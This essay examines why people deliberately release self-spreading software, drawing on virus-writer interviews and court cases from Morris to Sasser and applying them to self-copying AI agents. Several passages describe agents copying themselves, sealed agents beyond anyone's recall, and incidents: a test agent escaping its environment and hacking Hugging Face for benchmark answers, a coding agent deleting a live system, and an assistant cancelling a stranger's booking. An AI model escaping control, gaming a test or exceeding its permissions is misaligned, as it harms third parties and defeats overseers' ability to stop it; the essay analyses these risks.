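# Why people would release uncontrolled AI agents on purpose

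## What self-spreading software and AI agents are, and what counts as deliberate release

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves, and people have been writing and releasing them since the 1980s. Since 2023, some people have also started AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model, and left them to act on the internet with little or no supervision. Owners can give up control of software on purpose, although much of the worry about uncontrolled AI is about systems whose owners meant to keep control. Viruses and worms provide the longest record of people deliberately releasing software this way. Because releases of AI agents are few and recent, most of what we know about the motives comes from that older record.

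### Viruses, worms, payloads and botnets

A virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files. It moves with its host, and somebody usually has to open the infected file before the virus can run. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without a host file, often through a flaw in software already running and listening on the network. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) make nearly the same distinction in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* but acknowledge that it isn't sharp.

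In practice the difference is mostly speed. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, spread without anyone supervising it and took roughly twelve hours to infect some 360,000 machines, probably almost all the ones it could reach. Weaver and colleagues estimated that it could have done the same in under fifteen minutes with a faster way of finding targets.

The payload is whatever a virus or worm does besides spreading, such as deleting files, relaying spam or collecting credit card numbers. In 2003, by far the most common case was a payload that was missing or too buggy to work. Such a worm can still do damage, because the copying alone puts load on machines and clogs networks. A virus or worm is "in the wild" once it is spreading on the computers of people who did not agree to it.

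Some payloads open a connection back to the person who released them. A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator commands remotely through such connections. Weaver and colleagues, who call the infected machines "zombies", worried that someone with 100,000 or a million of them could simultaneously attack the internet's address system, the sites that distribute software updates and the channels that defenders use to respond.

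### AI agents and the two ways to copy one

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. By itself, it answers a question and stops. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to take many steps towards a goal. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. The operator is the person who starts the agent and sets its goals.

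*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. By that definition, an operator who doesn't approve each step is using the product normally.

The model itself is a large file of numbers. Some companies keep their models closed, meaning they hold the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months.

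Copying an agent can mean copying the file that holds its model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model might have 500 billion parameters, which take up a terabyte at two bytes each. Uploading that file over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days, and the copy would then need a lot of expensive hardware to run on. For a closed model, somebody would first have to steal the file from a company that guards it.

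Copying an agent without its model takes much less data. A handful of text files, which hold the agent's name, instructions and notes, make it different from other agents. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, posted on the forum LessWrong early in 2026, puts these files at about 50 kilobytes for an agent on OpenClaw, a free agent program that became hugely popular that winter. Even with a long history attached, the files would upload over the same slow line in about a second. Like the original, the copy sends its text to a model on some company's servers and gets the next step back.

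In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself, and goes to bed. BobClaw uses her account at a hosting company to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, copies its own text files across and starts the new instance, so two agents are running by morning.

The light method depends on other people's services. The hosting company can shut the server down, the model's provider can refuse the requests, and a bank can block the card that pays for both. Open-weight models reduce the dependence on any one provider, since an agent that one company cuts off can switch to a model that runs elsewhere. They also make the heavy method easier, because the model weights can be downloaded for free instead of stolen. The essay predicts that shutting down an agent will range from simple to very difficult, and that the hardest case will be an agent that uses an open model on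 hosting that no single company controls.

### Writing, publishing and releasing

People often confuse writing a worm, publishing it, and releasing it. Writing a worm means producing code that could spread, and publishing it means making that code available to others. Releasing it means starting it where it can reach other people's computers without their consent. The term "virus writer" covers anyone who writes the code, even if they never publish or release it.

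Writing a worm and releasing it are separate acts. Weaver and colleagues mention CRClean, a worm that was never released. Its author designed it to wait for an attack from another worm, Code Red II, then break into the attacking machine, remove Code Red II and install itself there. The student who designed the ILOVEYOU worm proposed it as a thesis project before it began to spread. Whoever released the Slapper worm had taken the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper, and added a new method of breaking in. By 2003 there were also toolkits for making email worms, which let people release worms they would have struggled to write themselves.

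The gap between writing software and releasing it is wider for AI agents. OpenClaw's developers published a program, and the developers of an open-weight model publish a file, but neither act starts an agent. Someone who downloads both and starts an agent has written perhaps a page of instructions. So evidence about why people write self-spreading code doesn't necessarily explain why people release it, and for agents, writing the code may hardly matter.

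### A test for deliberate release

Deliberate release means knowingly setting software to act on other people's systems or the open internet without supervision or a way to recall it. That breaks down into three conditions, all of which have to hold for some particular person:

1. Choice. The person chose to start the software there.
2. Knowledge. The person knew that it would act without anyone approving each step.
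3. Letting go. The person knowingly gave up the means of supervising or stopping it, or never kept any.

It is easy to establish that people who release this software know it will act without their approval. A worm would be useless if it asked for permission at every machine, and agents sell because they work through long tasks alone. Most of the hard cases are about whether someone has given up control, which can happen to different degrees.

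*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing levels of independence. At the lowest level, the operator pays for everything and can end the agent by closing the process or revoking its passwords. At the next, the agent earns at least what it costs to run, but it still sits on one host, and whoever controls that host can switch it off. Above that are agents that copy themselves to new machines faster than anyone shuts down the existing copies. An agent at the top level also revises its own methods as conditions change, and its developer can launch it and leave it to run unattended. Qu and colleagues knew of no agent at the top level when they wrote in April 2026.

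An unsupervised agent is one that its operator could stop but does not watch. An agent is beyond recall when its operator can no longer stop it, either because it was designed that way or because it has copied itself elsewhere.

The hardware to put an agent beyond recall by design exists. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run inside sealed processors and generate their own cryptographic keys there, so that nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract the keys or inspect its state. People use this arrangement mostly to earn money, and they usually keep a separate set of owner keys, so sealing an agent does not by itself mean abandoning it. If the owner dies, though, the agent can keep running with nobody able to recall it, even though nobody chose to release it.

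### What the test leaves out

Accidents in ordinary use don't count as deliberate release, even when an agent does far more than it was asked to do, because the operator didn't mean to give up control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live system and caused a thirteen-hour outage. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports a smaller accident, in which an Australian asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class and it exploited a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's place.

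Similarly, an agent's escape from a company's tests isn't a deliberate release, because a company that is careless about containment still hasn't chosen to let the agent out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent running on its models on a hacking benchmark when the agent got out of a supposedly isolated environment. It broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the benchmark's answers. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes one expert who called the outcome "clearly unintended" and another who found the testing perhaps "slightly reckless".

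An attacker who keeps control of an agent has not released it either. Anthropic reported that people had misused one of its models in 2025 for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. Even in attacks this automated, the agent is a tool as long as the attackers choose the targets and can stop it.

Botnets fall partly on each side of this line. The worm that builds a botnet spreads without its author approving individual infections, but the author still controls the infected machines. Some authors kept looser control, as with the Hybris worm, which checked internet newsgroups for new modules and verified their cryptographic signatures before running them. It seems fairest to judge the two functions separately and say that the author released the spreading mechanism but kept control of the payload.

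Deliberate release doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain. This definition doesn't depend on how the systems got there. Bollinger and colleagues do distinguish by origin, separating malicious use, where a human directs the AI as a tool, from loss of control, where the system acts outside human direction. Deliberate release belongs partly to each category because a human chooses to release a system that then acts without human direction.

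### Three invented cases

A programmer rents servers with cryptocurrency, starts an agent with instructions to cover its own costs and copy itself whenever it can afford to, and then deletes her own passwords. This is a deliberate release of an agent beyond recall because she knowingly chose to give up control of it. It would still be one if she hoped the agent would only write poems.

Suppose a thief sends an agent into the payroll systems of several companies. He reads its reports every hour, picks the next target himself and shuts the agent down when he has the money. He hasn't released the agent, because he keeps control of it, even though he may well do more damage than the programmer.

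A hobbyist who sets up an agent to post on forums and argue with strangers is harder to classify. He pays for a year of hosting, keeps the password and means to read the logs every evening. After a week he gets bored and stops looking, and he knows that he has stopped. He clearly acted by choice and with knowledge, but it is less clear that he let go of the agent. He could shut it down in a minute on any day of the year, and he never decided to abandon it. But that ability is of little use if he doesn't know when he needs to use it. He probably released an unsupervised agent when he knew that nobody was watching and left it running. Someone who thinks an unused off switch still counts as control would disagree, so the hobbyist's case should be counted separately from the programmer's. Alice, asleep while BobClaw copies itself, has not released it, assuming that she checks in the morning.

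Outsiders will often be unable to apply the test. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) compares a lost AI to a pet without a tag. It also describes an AI that its owner made untraceable on purpose, perhaps with an anonymous cryptocurrency address to pay its bills. Someone who finds either agent can't see who owns it, and would need evidence about the owner to tell the two cases apart.

### Motives

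Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do make room for release. Control over AI can be lost gradually as society comes to depend on it, they write, or by accident, or intentionally, and their example of the intentional kind is a rogue actor who unleashes an AI to do harm. But harm is only one of the reasons a person might have. Five motives are enough to sort most cases:

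- Curiosity is the wish to find out whether something works, or what it will do.
- Status is the wish for standing among people whose opinion counts, often others who do the same thing.
- Profit is money, or anything the person can turn into money.
- Ideology is the conviction that the release serves a cause. The cause may be political or national, or it may be a belief about what AI ought to be free to do.
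- The wish to do harm makes damage the purpose. Where damage is a means of getting paid, the motive is profit.

People can have several of these motives at once, and they can be wrong or dishonest about which one moved them. Qu and colleagues give nearly the same list for AI agents: profit, open-ended experiment, ideology and malice. They compare the experimenters to the people behind early Bitcoin and the World Wide Web. Their list leaves out status, an obvious motive in a field where people show off their agents in public.

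Indifference to consequences is not on the list because it gives nobody a reason to act. Plenty of people don't care what a worm would do to strangers, and almost none of them release one. Indifference removes a reason for holding back, and it can do that for a person with any of the five motives. A curious student may not care whose machines crash. A thief may not care that a hospital is on the network he is robbing, and an activist may accept harm to bystanders. Someone who wants to do harm usually has a particular target and may be indifferent to everyone else. Indifference also differs from ignorance, which means not foreseeing the damage at all. The two can look much the same from outside, but a warning may stop someone who is ignorant of the damage and will do little to stop someone who doesn't care about it.

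In 2003, Weaver and colleagues listed eight kinds of attacker who might use a worm. Most of these correspond to the five motives.

| Heading in the 2003 list | What it covers | Motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental curiosity | People who tinker with viruses and worms; the Morris worm of 1988, "an experiment which escaped" | Curiosity |
| Pride and power | Individuals and small groups who hit random targets to show what they can do | Status, sometimes the wish to do harm |
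| Commercial advantage | Manipulating markets, or cutting buyers off from a competitor | Profit |
| Extortion and criminal gain | Threatening to knock a site offline, stealing card numbers, relaying spam | Profit |
| Random protest | A disturbed loner with patience and skill, on the model of the Unabomber | The wish to do harm, or ideology |
| Political protest | The Yaha worm, which attacked Pakistani government websites | Ideology |
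| Terrorism | Groups that want to cause large economic losses | Ideology together with the wish to do harm |
| Cyber warfare | States that attack another country's economy or infrastructure | No single personal motive |

Security researchers compiled the list as a threat analysis, without interviewing attackers, and they call it representative, not exhaustive. For commercial advantage, random protest, terrorism and cyber warfare, they name no actual worm, only people or states that could plausibly use one. The headings also mix attackers' motives with their identities. This matters little for extortion, where one more or less implies the other. It matters more for cyber warfare, because the government has its own purpose, while the programmer who writes the worm may do it out of patriotism or simply because it is their job.

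## What virus writers told interviewers

Much of the first-hand evidence about why people wrote viruses in the 1990s comes from one researcher, Sarah Gordon, who took up the subject after her own computer was infected. In the PBS Frontline interview *Studying the Psychology of Virus Writers and Hackers*, she recalled meeting virus writers on message networks, at universities and sometimes "at the mall". She thought they talked to her because she wasn't judging them. In *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994), Gordon set out to check the popular view of virus writers as maniacs and sociopaths, and her main conclusion was that there was no generic virus writer.

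### Who answered

Gordon sent a survey to 47 virus writers she knew of, through underground bulletin boards in the United States, Europe, Australia and South America. Eighteen filled it in. Another 43 people from the virus-writing scene didn't want to fill it in but agreed to talk about their motives and histories, and three sent hostile replies, for a total of 64 responses.

Gordon assumed that roughly 100 people had written the 150 or so viruses then in the wild, and estimated that she had heard from about half of them. That seems optimistic, because it requires most respondents to have written one of those 150 viruses, and she acknowledged that she couldn't tell who had written what. Some respondents may just have wanted to take part, or to discredit the study. If every known virus had a different author, there would have been up to 4,500 virus writers, and the 64 replies would have come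 from under 2% of them.

The respondents were also volunteers. A virus writer who enjoyed wrecking strangers' computers had little reason to answer a long questionnaire about his parents and friends, so the sample probably leans towards thoughtful, polite people. Gordon was more confident about the four people she picked for case studies, all of whom had written viruses that turned up in the wild.

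### Four writers and a test of moral reasoning

To compare her subjects with other people of their age, Gordon used a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who tracked how people's reasons for calling something right or wrong change as they grow up. It has six stages:

1. Right is whatever avoids punishment.
2. Right is whatever earns a reward or meets a need.
3. Right is having good motives and the approval of others.
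4. Right is keeping the rules of society.
5. Right is what serves everybody's welfare, under impartial rules.
6. Right is following universal principles that one has chosen for oneself. Few people reason this way consistently.

The usual test of moral development is a story about Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A pharmacist has the one drug that might save her and charges ten times what it costs him. Heinz can raise only half the price, and when the pharmacist turns him down, he breaks in and steals the drug. The respondent's reasons matter more than whether he approves of the theft. Gordon also set small math puzzles, such as finding the number that is 30 less than three times itself. One respondent tried numbers until one worked, while another wrote x = 3x − 30 and solved it to get 15. Gordon treated the difference as a clue to moral development because earlier research had linked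 abstract reasoning to the higher stages.

The adolescent in Gordon's case studies was 16, lived with both parents in a comfortable home and struck her as polite and thoughtful. He had written some twenty viruses and believed three or four had got into the wild. He said Heinz was right to steal because it was for a good cause, and Gordon placed him at stage 2. The college student was 18 and had started at about 15, after coming across the Stoned virus. He had read Kant, Mill and Aristotle and felt closest to Mill, who wanted people to have as much freedom as possible without harming others, though he admitted he sometimes fell short. He reasoned at stage 4, slightly above average.

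The employed adult also reached stage 4. He called virus writing a pointless exercise but helped distribute viruses, which he said was "not illegal". The fourth subject, a former virus writer, was a college student who described his parents as controlling. He reached stages 4 and 5, and occasionally 6. He started writing viruses out of curiosity and wrote more when he was bored. He quit because he had no time, had run out of interesting things to do with viruses and didn't want the stigma.

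Gordon concluded that the young virus writers were morally typical for their age and that the adult ones were below the norm. She also questioned people who had never written a virus. The adults in that group reasoned at stage 5, which none of the adult virus writers did regularly.

Both halves of this conclusion are weaker than they sound. Gordon herself noted that adult men are typically at stage 4 and only sometimes at stage 5, which would make her adult subject unremarkable. She didn't give the size of the comparison group, and she warned that the comparison settled nothing. She also cited Kohlberg's finding that 80% of ten-year-olds' moral judgements fall at stage 2, and further work that placed most criminals at stages 1 and 2, so her 16-year-old subject, at stage 2, looks somewhat behind. Still, the case studies show that a person could release viruses and reason about right and wrong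 in fairly ordinary ways. Gordon could not say what had led any of her subjects to viruses.

### The reasons they gave

Five years later, Gordon's three-part series *Virus Writers* (1999), in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, reviewed the reasons she had heard since the early days. She separated the justifications writers gave in public from what she thought their motives were, though the two overlap. The table compares both with the five motives of curiosity, status, profit, ideology and the wish to do harm.

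| Reason | Example | Nearest motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | The former writer, who wanted to see how viruses worked | Curiosity |
| Research | Writers who claimed a right to experiment and to educate the public | Curiosity, if sincere |
| Freedom of information | "Information wants to be free" | Ideology |
| Affection | The Ivana virus, which carried a declaration of love | None |
| Peer approval | Joining a group and marking its turf | Status |
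| Political protest | The Stoned_June4th virus, about Beijing | Ideology |
| Warning society | Writers who wanted to expose flaws in Microsoft's products, or thought that people trusted computers with too much | Ideology |
| Defiance | Writers who reacted to a ban, or to taunts from antivirus researchers | Status, or none |
| Habit | A writer who compared viruses to smoking | None |

Virus writers rarely mentioned profit or harm as motives, and none of Gordon's four subjects admitted to either. The college student complained in 1994 about so-called researchers who sold their virus collections, and in a follow-up two years later Gordon listed malice among the reasons people cited, along with boredom, fame, exploration and peer pressure. No one in the 1994 study seemed to be targeting governments or the military. The teenagers and students had practically no enemy in mind, and the adults named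 "Society" as theirs.

In the early days, a few antivirus researchers helped to cause some viruses by taunting virus writers. The researchers told the writers they were too stupid to make a virus that did a particular thing, and soon afterwards a virus would appear that did it, or tried to.

Gordon rejected the claim to be doing research. She argued that research has goals and a method, and that nobody whose computer caught a virus had agreed to be part of an experiment. One active virus writer agreed with her. He told her in 1999 that people who claimed to write viruses for educational purposes were lying, and that he thought he had once told the same lie in an interview. He also said that releasing viruses was irresponsible and that he didn't know why he put his own on a web page. Viruses had fascinated him ever since one infected his computer. He collected and wrote them, but he also spent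 time anonymously helping strangers remove infections, and he felt bad when he had nothing to do with viruses at all. The best word he could find for it was "hobby", something like tennis or stamp collecting.

That admission weakens one of the most common justifications in Gordon's collection. It also suggests that some people release viruses without much of a reason. This man published his viruses and left it to others to start them, but once he had the hobby and the web page, he may have put up another without much thought.

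### Against damage, but releasing anyway

Three of the four subjects in 1994 said that they disliked destructive code, though all four had put viruses into circulation. They seem to have used "destructive" to describe only the payload, and to have considered a virus harmless if it deleted nothing, even if thousands of strangers had to find and remove it. When Gordon asked the former writer whether his viruses were destructive, he answered, "They can't be!" In the first part of the 1999 series, Gordon quoted someone who made the same distinction on behalf of VicodinES, a virus writer whom others linked to that year's Melissa virus. This person said that VicodinES hated destructive payloads but "just loves to annoy people".

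Other writers argued that someone else was responsible. Those who put code online said they forced nobody to download it, and one wrote that if his code damaged a computer, the blame lay with whoever had used it so immaturely. The adolescent felt "almost sorry" for the people who caught his viruses. When one of his viruses turned up on a CD-ROM, he supposed that a local enthusiast had uploaded the infected file to a bulletin board. Gordon told PBS Frontline that writers dropped this argument as they grew up, once they saw that it was a rationalisation.

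The argument has some merit when the writer really did stop at publishing, or earlier. In the second part of the series, Gordon described writers who sent their viruses only to antivirus researchers, to show what they could do without exposing the public, and others who kept their code to themselves. In October 1993, 71 of about 3,200 known viruses were spreading in the wild. By May 1999, about 150 of 30,000 were, or half of one percent. Some of the rest were probably released but failed to spread. Still, most viruses seem to have caused the public little trouble, and far more were probably written than released.

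Gordon attributed the gap between belief and behaviour mainly to age. Teenagers who know that it's wrong to stay out after curfew do it anyway, and she cited research in which children who behaved well in one setting often didn't in another. People become more consistent as they get older. It probably also mattered that virus writers seldom met the people whose computers they had infected. In her 1996 follow-up, Gordon reported that a user whose computer had been infected by one of the college student's viruses confronted him about it. The student then said publicly that virus writing was wrong whatever the intent, and he gave it up despite pressure from his friends to go back.

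His problem looks more like ignorance than indifference, because meeting a victim changed his mind. The former virus writer is harder to classify. He told Gordon that he hadn't thought about whether writing viruses was right while he was doing it, and maintained that he had had little impact because none of his viruses were common.

### Ageing out and replacement

Gordon expected most young writers to stop on their own. She called this ageing out, criminologists' term for how most delinquents give up crime as they reach adulthood. She reasoned that if her subjects were normal young people, their behaviour would come to match their beliefs, and they would lose interest in viruses or come to disapprove of them.

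By 1999 the former writer had not gone back to writing viruses, and the college student had quit and gone to work in the software industry. The adolescent had moved from writing viruses to distributing them by 1996, while telling his friends that writing them was wrong. Gordon still expected him to quit. The adult was still distributing viruses in 1996, and Gordon later lost touch with him. These cases are thin support for a general rule that virus writers age out, because the former writer had stopped before the study began and Gordon saw only one of her four subjects quit.

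Larger samples exist for young computer offenders in general. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) follows 1,041 people whom police and others in the UK referred to a scheme meant to steer them away from computer crime. The share with a later proven offence of any kind was 19.4% among those referred at 14 or 15, 13.9% at 16 or 17, and 11.9% at 18 to 24. None of the 56 people aged 25 or over had one.

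The pattern fits ageing out only loosely, because it covers offences of every kind. Only six of the 1,041 people had a later proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main law against hacking. The agency had also followed some people for years and others for only a few months.

Ageing out shortens the time that any one person spends releasing viruses, but it needn't reduce the number of people doing it in a given year, because younger people can replace those who quit. Gordon thought she kept hearing the same arguments because each new set of teenagers discovered them afresh. The turnover also left newcomers with poor role models, since the adults who stayed tended to be the ones who hadn't matured.

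By 1996 Gordon had also noticed virus writers who were already adults, so ageing out didn't apply to them. She called them "New Age" virus writers. They were more technically skilled than the teenagers, understood networks, and rarely signed their work. Three years later the average age in one well-known group was 23, its oldest member was 33, and Gordon had talked with virus writers in their forties.

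Gordon also worried that virus writing was becoming respectable. The former writer had told her in 1994 that demystifying viruses would stop everyone but malicious people from writing them. Within two years anyone could download thousands of viruses from the web, and some university teachers were setting them as exercises. Gordon thought people minded viruses less as a result, and that people only age out of behaviour they come to see as wrong.

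The shift in age seems real, but claims about the New Age writers' motives are largely guesswork. Because they kept quiet about their work, Gordon had to infer much of what she said about them from the sophistication of their code.

### Later interviews with young offenders

More recent researchers have mostly interviewed people who broke into accounts or knocked websites and rival gamers offline. Those attackers usually pick a target and keep control of the tool, so their motives may differ from those of someone who releases a virus to spread wherever it can. Even so, the findings from these interviews overlap considerably with Gordon's.

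The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) draws on a relatively small number of debriefs with offenders. Their average age was 17, compared with 37 in the agency's drugs cases and 39 in its financial crime cases, according to BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. Few had set out to make money. They liked solving the problem and impressing people online. The agency also listed the belief that hacking has no victims as one of the things that drew them in.

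Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* quotes one interviewee, Subject 7, as saying "it made me popular". He had gone to jail for fraud as well as hacking, so popularity may not have been his only motive. People explaining themselves to the police have an obvious reason to talk about curiosity and friends before money.

Five years later, the National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found broadly the same motives, with a sense of belonging and recognition near the top. Of 67 young people involved in attacks that flood a target with traffic, eight went on to more serious computer crime. The agency also thought some gamers who hire such attacks don't know they are committing an offence. It is unclear how common this is, because the same assessment has "most" in one place and "a minority" in another.

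Very few women appear in any of these accounts. In 1994 Gordon knew of only two who were directly involved, and by 1999 she had come across several who wrote viruses. In the 2022 assessment, women and girls made up about 40% of UK gamers but less than 1% of people referred for computer crime.

In the newest of these studies, published in 2026, Leukfeldt and Bekkers interviewed 22 criminal hackers in the Netherlands and the UK. Police had caught 15 of them, and the other seven identified themselves. Some got into hacking through people they met in online games, while others taught themselves, mostly alone. They were curious and tried out what they had learned, and the line between legal and illegal blurred as they went. Reputation and money could become motives later. If that is typical, it is a poor idea to ask a hacker for a single reason, because he may have started for one reason and carried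 on for another.

The ten men interviewed for *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* (2024) talked about the challenge, feeling elite and having "control over the machine". The lead researcher spent months posting on hacker forums to find them, and most would only answer by text, which protected their anonymity but made their stories harder to check. Gordon had the same problem thirty years earlier, when she arranged for some of her subjects to chat through an anonymous computer so that she couldn't trace them.

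Excuses may also form after the fact. For *Hacker journeys*, Machande, Joinson and Smith (2025) interviewed seven former hackers, who had often started hacking as a kind of game and only later blamed the victims and played down the damage. The same could easily be true of the virus writers who told Gordon that nobody had to download their code. Gordon's own aims may also have influenced her account a little. In her doctoral submission, *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security* (Gordon Ford, 2004), she explained that she had published the research partly to dispel myths about virus writers, which gave her some reason to dwell on the normal ones.

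It would help to know why people with the same skills say they held back. In *Self-reported motivations for engaging in or desisting from cyber-dependent offending*, Payne, Maras and colleagues asked both offenders and non-offenders about their reasons, but they surveyed 175 skilled people who had not offended and only seven who had. With so few offenders, it's hard to tell whether curiosity leads people to release viruses or is just common among young programmers, most of whom never release anything.

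## What court cases and confessions show

Gordon often couldn't tell which viruses her subjects had written. A court case ties a named person to a particular program, so we can compare what he said he wanted with what he built. Six releases are well enough known for that: Robert Morris's worm (1988), David Smith's Melissa virus (1999), Onel de Guzman's ILOVEYOU (2000), Jan de Wit's Anna Kournikova (2001), Sven Jaschan's Sasser (2004) and Mirai, which three young Americans built in 2016.

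These cases include only authors who were caught, and most of them explained themselves when claiming a good motive could help them. An author's account deserves more weight if the code supports it, if he gave it before anyone suspected him, or if it makes him look worse.

### Morris and the worm of 1988

Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he had found several security flaws and wanted to release a worm that exploited them to show how poorly networks were protected. He released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell.

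Morris meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so it had to avoid slowing machines down. Before copying itself onto a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a copy's presence, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it detected one. He also expected copies to disappear when somebody shut a machine down, typically every week or two.

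The ratio of one in seven was far too high. At the University of Chicago, one machine logged more than 225 attempts to infect it in a single night. If a machine that already had the worm answered "yes" each time, one in seven of those attempts would still add a copy, for about 32 extra copies. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, describes a slightly different mechanism with much the same effect, in which one copy in seven never checked for others and the rest were slow to quit. He reports estimates that the worm reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5–10% of the internet, and some became so loaded that they stopped working.

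There is good evidence that this surprised Morris. On the night of the release he phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with instructions for stopping the worm. Morris had not yet been named, so he wasn't calling to help his case in court. The network was so clogged that the warning took well over 24 hours to get around.

Morris's reason for releasing the worm is less certain. Spafford, who analysed the code at the time, noted that it contained nothing destructive, though Morris could easily have added destructive code. It also had no mechanism to stop its spread, and starting it took a complicated command, so Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had released it by accident or had meant it to stay small. Morris said at his trial that his intention was benign, but by 2003 he had made no other public statement about his motives. Spafford was still puzzled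 that year that so many people felt able to state them.

One feature of the worm hints that Morris acted out of curiosity. After roughly every fifteenth infection, it tried to send a one-byte message to a computer at Berkeley. The code was faulty and no messages arrived, but if it had worked, Morris could have used them to track where the worm had spread. Spafford thought the messages might equally have been meant to throw suspicion on Berkeley.

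### What the court required

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, and that prosecutors therefore had to prove he meant both to get into the machines and to stop people from using them.

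The government replied that "intentionally" applied only to the access, because a comma separated that part of the sentence from the rest. The Second Circuit did not think the comma settled this and looked at how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it used only before the access. The Senate committee said it was worried about people who get into someone else's files by mistake, a concern about access.

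Some evidence supported Morris. The House committee had called the new offence "malicious damage", and the Senate report said it was meant for people who intentionally alter or destroy data. The judges acknowledged this language but thought the wording and history of the provision outweighed it. They held that the government had to prove intent to gain unauthorised access, but not intent to cause damage.

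Morris also argued that he had authorisation, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail to other machines on the network. He said that at most he had exceeded his access. The court answered that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other computers, not to send mail, and that his worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. *Legal Implications*, a Stanford student project, reports that his lawyer, Thomas Guidoboni, called the law "perilously vague" because it treated well-meaning intruders as harshly as malicious ones. That is a fair criticism of how the law defined the crime, though the absence of a prison term suggests that his lack of malice led to a lighter sentence.

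Another appeals court took the same view of intent in 1996, when it rejected the argument in *United States v. Sablan* that a later version of the provision required intent to cause damage (Kerr, 2003). Congress has since divided the offence into grades based partly on whether the damage was intentional or reckless.

The ruling also limits what such cases can show about motive. Once prosecutors had shown that Morris meant to enter other people's computers, they didn't need to disprove his claim that he was demonstrating bad security. So the court's statement of his goal is probably closer to uncontested background than to a tested finding.

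### Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Anna Kournikova and Sasser

David Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, released the Melissa virus in March 1999. He used a stolen America Online account to post an infected document to a sex newsgroup, with a list of passwords for pornographic websites as bait. When someone opened the document, the virus mailed itself to the first fifty entries in that person's address book.

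Smith pleaded guilty that December. He told the court that he had expected any financial harm to be "minor and incidental" and that he had included features to prevent serious damage. The code partly supports this. Melissa was not designed to destroy files, and it marked each computer so that it would send only one batch of fifty messages from it. But that was a weak limit. If one recipient in ten opened the document, each infection would lead to five more, and the eighth round would add about 390,000, ignoring overlaps between address books. Smith accepted that Melissa had caused more than $80 million in damage.

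In his statement, he explained what he hadn't expected but not why he posted the virus. His use of a stolen account shows that he knew he had something to hide. He received 20 months in federal prison and a $5,000 fine, after a long period of helping the FBI identify other virus writers, including Jan de Wit.

In May 2000, just after the ILOVEYOU worm had spread from Manila across the world, Onel de Guzman told reporters he might have released it by accident. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case against him that August because the country had no law at the time against what he was accused of doing. Almost twenty years later, he admitted to the journalist Geoff White that he had released the worm on purpose.

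He told White that he had wanted passwords so that he could get online without paying. An earlier version worked only in Manila. He removed that limit out of curiosity, sent the worm to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. He said he hadn't expected it to reach the United States and Europe.

This confession is more believable than the first account, because he had nothing to gain from it in court and it made him look worse. It also fits the program, since ILOVEYOU tried to download a password-stealing tool. But ILOVEYOU also mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book and overwrote picture files, neither of which he needed for free internet access. By common estimates, it infected tens of millions of computers. His motive was part profit, in the sense of getting something worth money, and part curiosity. Ideology may have played a part too, since his student proposal had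 defended taking internet access from people who paid for it.

In February 2001, Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old living in the Dutch town of Sneek, used a ready-made toolkit to make an email worm disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. He turned himself in within days. He said in an online statement that he had wanted to show that people had learned nothing from the ILOVEYOU worm, that he meant no harm, and that those who opened the attachment were themselves to blame.

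The worm deleted nothing, which fits his claim that he meant no harm. His claim that he was naive about the consequences is weaker, because he worked in a computer shop and collected viruses. The Dutch court held that against him and sentenced him to 150 hours of community service. The FBI had documented about $166,000 in losses at 55 companies, which was surely a small part of the total.

Sven Jaschan, a German student, wrote the Sasser worm when he was 17 and released it around his 18th birthday, in the spring of 2004. It spread through a flaw in Windows, so users didn't need to open anything to be infected, and it made many computers restart over and over. A Finnish bank closed its branches as a precaution, and the British coastguard had to go back to paper maps.

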